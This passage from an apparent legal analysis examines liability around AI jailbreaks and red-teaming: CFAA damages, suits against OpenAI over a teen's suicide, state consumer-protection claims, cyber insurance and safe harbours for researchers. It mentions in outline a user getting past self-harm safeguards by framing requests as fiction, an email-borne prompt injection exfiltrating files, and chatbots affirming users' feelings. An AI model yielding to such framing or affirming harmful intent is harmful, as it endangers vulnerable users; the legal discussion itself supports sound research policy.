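| Changing the filter | $8,000 | $0 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Total | $11,003 | $0 to $3,000 | $0 | $11,000 |

Contract damages would not include the $3, which the subscription already covered. A court might award the $3,000 as a foreseeable cost of the breach. It would probably not award the $8,000, because the weakness existed before the subscriber found it and the new filter protects the provider against everyone else. A term like Anthropic's on losses and legal fees might increase the damages.

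The CFAA claim meets the $5,000 threshold only if the court counts the cost of the new filter, because the $3,000 spent on checking is not enough. If the subscriber had told nobody, the provider might never have noticed the jailbreak and would have spent nothing, so most of the loss in this example results from the subscriber's report.

### Charging the person who reports a flaw

Pfefferkorn worries most that companies can use the CFAA this way against security researchers. A company that finds a flaw in its own product pays for the repair as a cost of doing business. If an outsider reports the same flaw, the company can call the repair a loss and sue for it, even though the outsider damaged nothing. Pfefferkorn borrows a comparison with someone who walks through a doorway with no lock, warns the owner, and then has to pay for a lock.

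The charge would be even more arbitrary for a jailbreak, because a company may revise a filter once in response to hundreds of attacks and to complaints from users whose harmless requests the filter had blocked. The company would have to decide how much of that work one person caused, and it would benefit from a high figure.

Pfefferkorn proposes two amendments. The first would prevent the cost of repairing a vulnerability from meeting the $5,000 threshold on its own. The second could require a plaintiff that failed to meet the threshold to pay the defendant's legal fees. A company could still sue if a researcher's test crashed its servers or destroyed data. In the example above, the first proposal would help the subscriber only if it were drafted to stop the provider from reaching $5,000 by adding the repair cost to the $3,000 it spent on checking.

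### The user's breach as a defence

Developers also use their terms to defend themselves when a user comes to harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Strict products liability makes a manufacturer responsible for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful.

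OpenAI answered that November, attributing the harm, in whole or in part, to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. It also argued that Raine had broken the ban on bypassing safety measures, as Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* reports. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused the company of trying to shift the blame onto the teenager.

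Besides its terms, OpenAI relied on arguments about what caused the death, which it could have made without a usage policy. It wrote that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about having had suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The terms are a weaker defence than they look, because minors can cancel most contracts and American courts generally do not let a manufacturer use a contract to escape strict liability for an injury. The breach therefore matters mainly as evidence of misuse. In California, a manufacturer has to allow for misuse it could reasonably foresee, although a user's own fault can reduce the damages. "Unforeseeable" is therefore the most important word in OpenAI's list and the hardest to defend, because a company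 that forbids people to ask for advice about self-harm, and to get round the safeguards against it, must have expected some of them to try.

Both sides say that Raine got past the safeguards. OpenAI treats this as his breach, while his parents, in their complaint, treat it as a failure of the product.

### Whether a foreseeable jailbreak is a defect

A product, such as a kitchen knife, is not defective just because someone can foreseeably misuse it. California courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The second test takes account of safer designs that the manufacturer could have used. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, a safer design may have been available.

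OpenAI could reply that refusing to reproduce a song does the user very little harm, while cutting off a conversation about suicide may abandon someone who is looking for help. A jury would have to weigh the risk of abandoning that person against the danger of letting the conversation continue. The argument is much weaker for requests about weapons, where Anthropic's filters have blocked most jailbreaks while flagging very few ordinary requests.

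The effort a jailbreak takes should matter too. A developer would struggle to call a method unforeseeable if a teenager can get past the safeguard by claiming to be writing a story, but it has a good argument that its design was reasonable if experts need a thousand hours. Stronger safeguards are also easier to present as a barrier under Kilovaty's theory, so they would help a developer in both kinds of lawsuit.

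Many claims against OpenAI do not depend on a jailbreak. In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs petitioned California's courts to handle their cases and Raine's together. They argued that features of ChatGPT's ordinary design, including its memory for intimate details, its human-like manner and its tendency to affirm whatever a user feels, made people psychologically dependent. The misuse defence is weak if the user only did what the product's design encouraged.

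The San Francisco court granted the request, which OpenAI had supported and the Raines had opposed, on 3 February 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) brought 12 cases together and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Both decisions are about managing the cases and don't address whether breaking the terms excuses the developer.

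Related cases have not resolved the point either. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit continue over a man who killed his mother and himself, but the decision was about overlap with the state cases, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against another chatbot company. The court did not decide whether a chatbot is a "product", which matters because strict liability does not normally apply to services. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq.

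The terms help a developer even less when someone other than the user is hurt, because a bystander never agreed to them. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a user had to jailbreak the model first, the developer could argue that the crime was harder to foresee, but repeated attempts to get past a safeguard might also have alerted the developer.

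### What a company says about its safeguards

States can sue a developer over what it told the public. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states also point out that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to get round.

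In a case like this, the jailbreak is evidence that the company's claims were false. The misuse defence fits badly, because a user's breach of the terms does not make an earlier statement about safety more accurate. OpenAI would do better to argue that it never promised safeguards nobody could defeat. A lot will depend on the wording of the company's claims, and a developer that publishes its failure rates is in a safer position than one that only calls its product safe for children.

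The states also raise the danger of "rogue" agents and cite OpenAI's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. An event that fell below California's threshold for a safety report can therefore still be used against the company in a consumer-protection suit.

### When an insurer might pay

A cyber-insurance policy pays only for the events it defines, and insurers word those definitions differently. Suppose a company's policy covers "unauthorised access" to its computers, and an email containing malicious instructions makes its AI assistant send out private files. The company would say that an outsider had used the assistant to get the files. The insurer might reply that the assistant had permission to open them and that the outsider never logged in.

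The same dispute arises under the CFAA, but it could end differently under an insurance policy. Under the CFAA, the rule of lenity resolves doubts in the defendant's favour, as it did for Perplexity. Courts usually resolve doubts about an insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it. The same attack could therefore be unauthorised access under the policy but not under the statute.

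Coaxing a chatbot into breaking its rules would not trigger this cyber insurance policy, since nobody has reached the company's files. If the family of an injured user sued, the developer would claim on its liability insurance instead. A developer that wants its cyber insurer to pay has a reason to call an event a security incident, even if it told the press that the event was only misuse.

### Promises not to sue or ban researchers

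An AI company can sue a researcher or ban them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers offer two protections for good-faith research that follows their rules for reporting flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would agree not to take legal action over the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would agree not to suspend researchers' accounts for it.

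The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher testing a safeguard looks much like someone trying to defeat it for bad reasons. If anyone could avoid a ban by claiming to be a researcher, the claim would be worthless. The proposal would either let independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers or give researchers a fair way to appeal a suspension. Either would reduce the company's power to choose who examines it.

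Developers have adopted parts of this. Anthropic runs verification programmes, and OpenAI rewards people who report safety flaws. But the companies mostly decide whom to approve. An outsider who tests a model without an invitation may not know whether the company will treat them as a researcher or a rule-breaker until it responds.

In 2026 HackerOne introduced a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised and not to sue over it. Terms written for conventional software flaws may not cover a test that only produces forbidden text, and the safe harbour addresses that uncertainty. But it protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. Even if a supermarket permitted tests of its recipe assistant, the provider of the underlying model could still close the researcher's account.

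Company promises also have a mixed record in conventional security research. Pfefferkorn describes disclosure programmes whose terms run to 20 or 30 pages, give researchers weak protection and let the company decide whether to take legal action. In 2019 it emerged that Voatz, which makes a mobile voting app, had referred a college student to law enforcement for research that complied with the terms of its reward programme at the time.

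Some lawyers would add a safe harbour to the CFAA itself, which would bind every company. Pfefferkorn is sceptical, because a rule strict enough to keep out malicious hackers may be too complicated for honest researchers to follow. The amendments on loss and legal fees are meant to avoid that problem, since a court would not have to judge whether the researcher had disclosed the flaw properly.

### The copyright exemption

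In 2024, researchers sought a DMCA exemption that would cover studies of bias and other harmful output from AI models. The US Copyright Office rejected it on the ground that prompting is not circumvention.

The refusal gave researchers some of what they wanted, because they can quote the Office's reasoning if a company sues them under the Act. But an exemption would have bound the courts, and the reasoning applies more clearly to prompting than to disabling a separate filter. Even an exemption would not have stopped companies from banning accounts or suing for breach of contract, which are the more likely threats.

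The next decision is due in 2027. Researchers would have a better case for an exemption if they could show that a company had used the Act to threaten someone over a test. OpenEvidence has sued under the Act over prompts, but it sued competitors rather than researchers.

### Why researchers want the security label and fear it

An exemption for good-faith security research exists, and the Justice Department borrowed its definition for the 2022 charging policy. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives racist answers may fall outside that definition, because they did not test a security flaw. Someone who finds an indirect prompt injection that exposes private files clearly falls within it. A jailbreak falls between these two cases, so a researcher who wants this protection has to argue that the jailbreak is a vulnerability.

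Federal law on sharing cybersecurity information defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help "the defeat of a security control". A model's tendency to obey certain prompts might qualify as a vulnerability if its refusals are a security control.

A company that wanted to sue the researcher would make the same argument. If the refusals are a security control, the researcher got past one, and the company can say that the area of the computer behind it was closed. If the jailbreak is a vulnerability, repairing it is part of the response, and the company can add the engineers' hours to its loss. The researcher could answer that a safeguard can improve security without closing off an area of the computer, but would have to argue this after being sued.

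The charging policy would not help the researcher in that lawsuit, and most CFAA cases are civil, according to a 2016 study that Pfefferkorn cites. The policy also does not bind the states. Missouri's governor threatened to have a journalist prosecuted for responsibly reporting serious flaws in a state agency's website, though the local prosecutor later found no criminal intent.

A researcher who rejects the label can say that they asked a public chatbot a question and it answered, which is a good defence to a hacking claim. But describing the test this way gives the company less reason to treat the report as urgent and leaves the researcher with no special protection if the company closes their account. Written permission before the test avoids most of this difficulty, because access the company has authorised is lawful whatever the flaw is called, but researchers who expect to embarrass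 the company are the least likely to get it.
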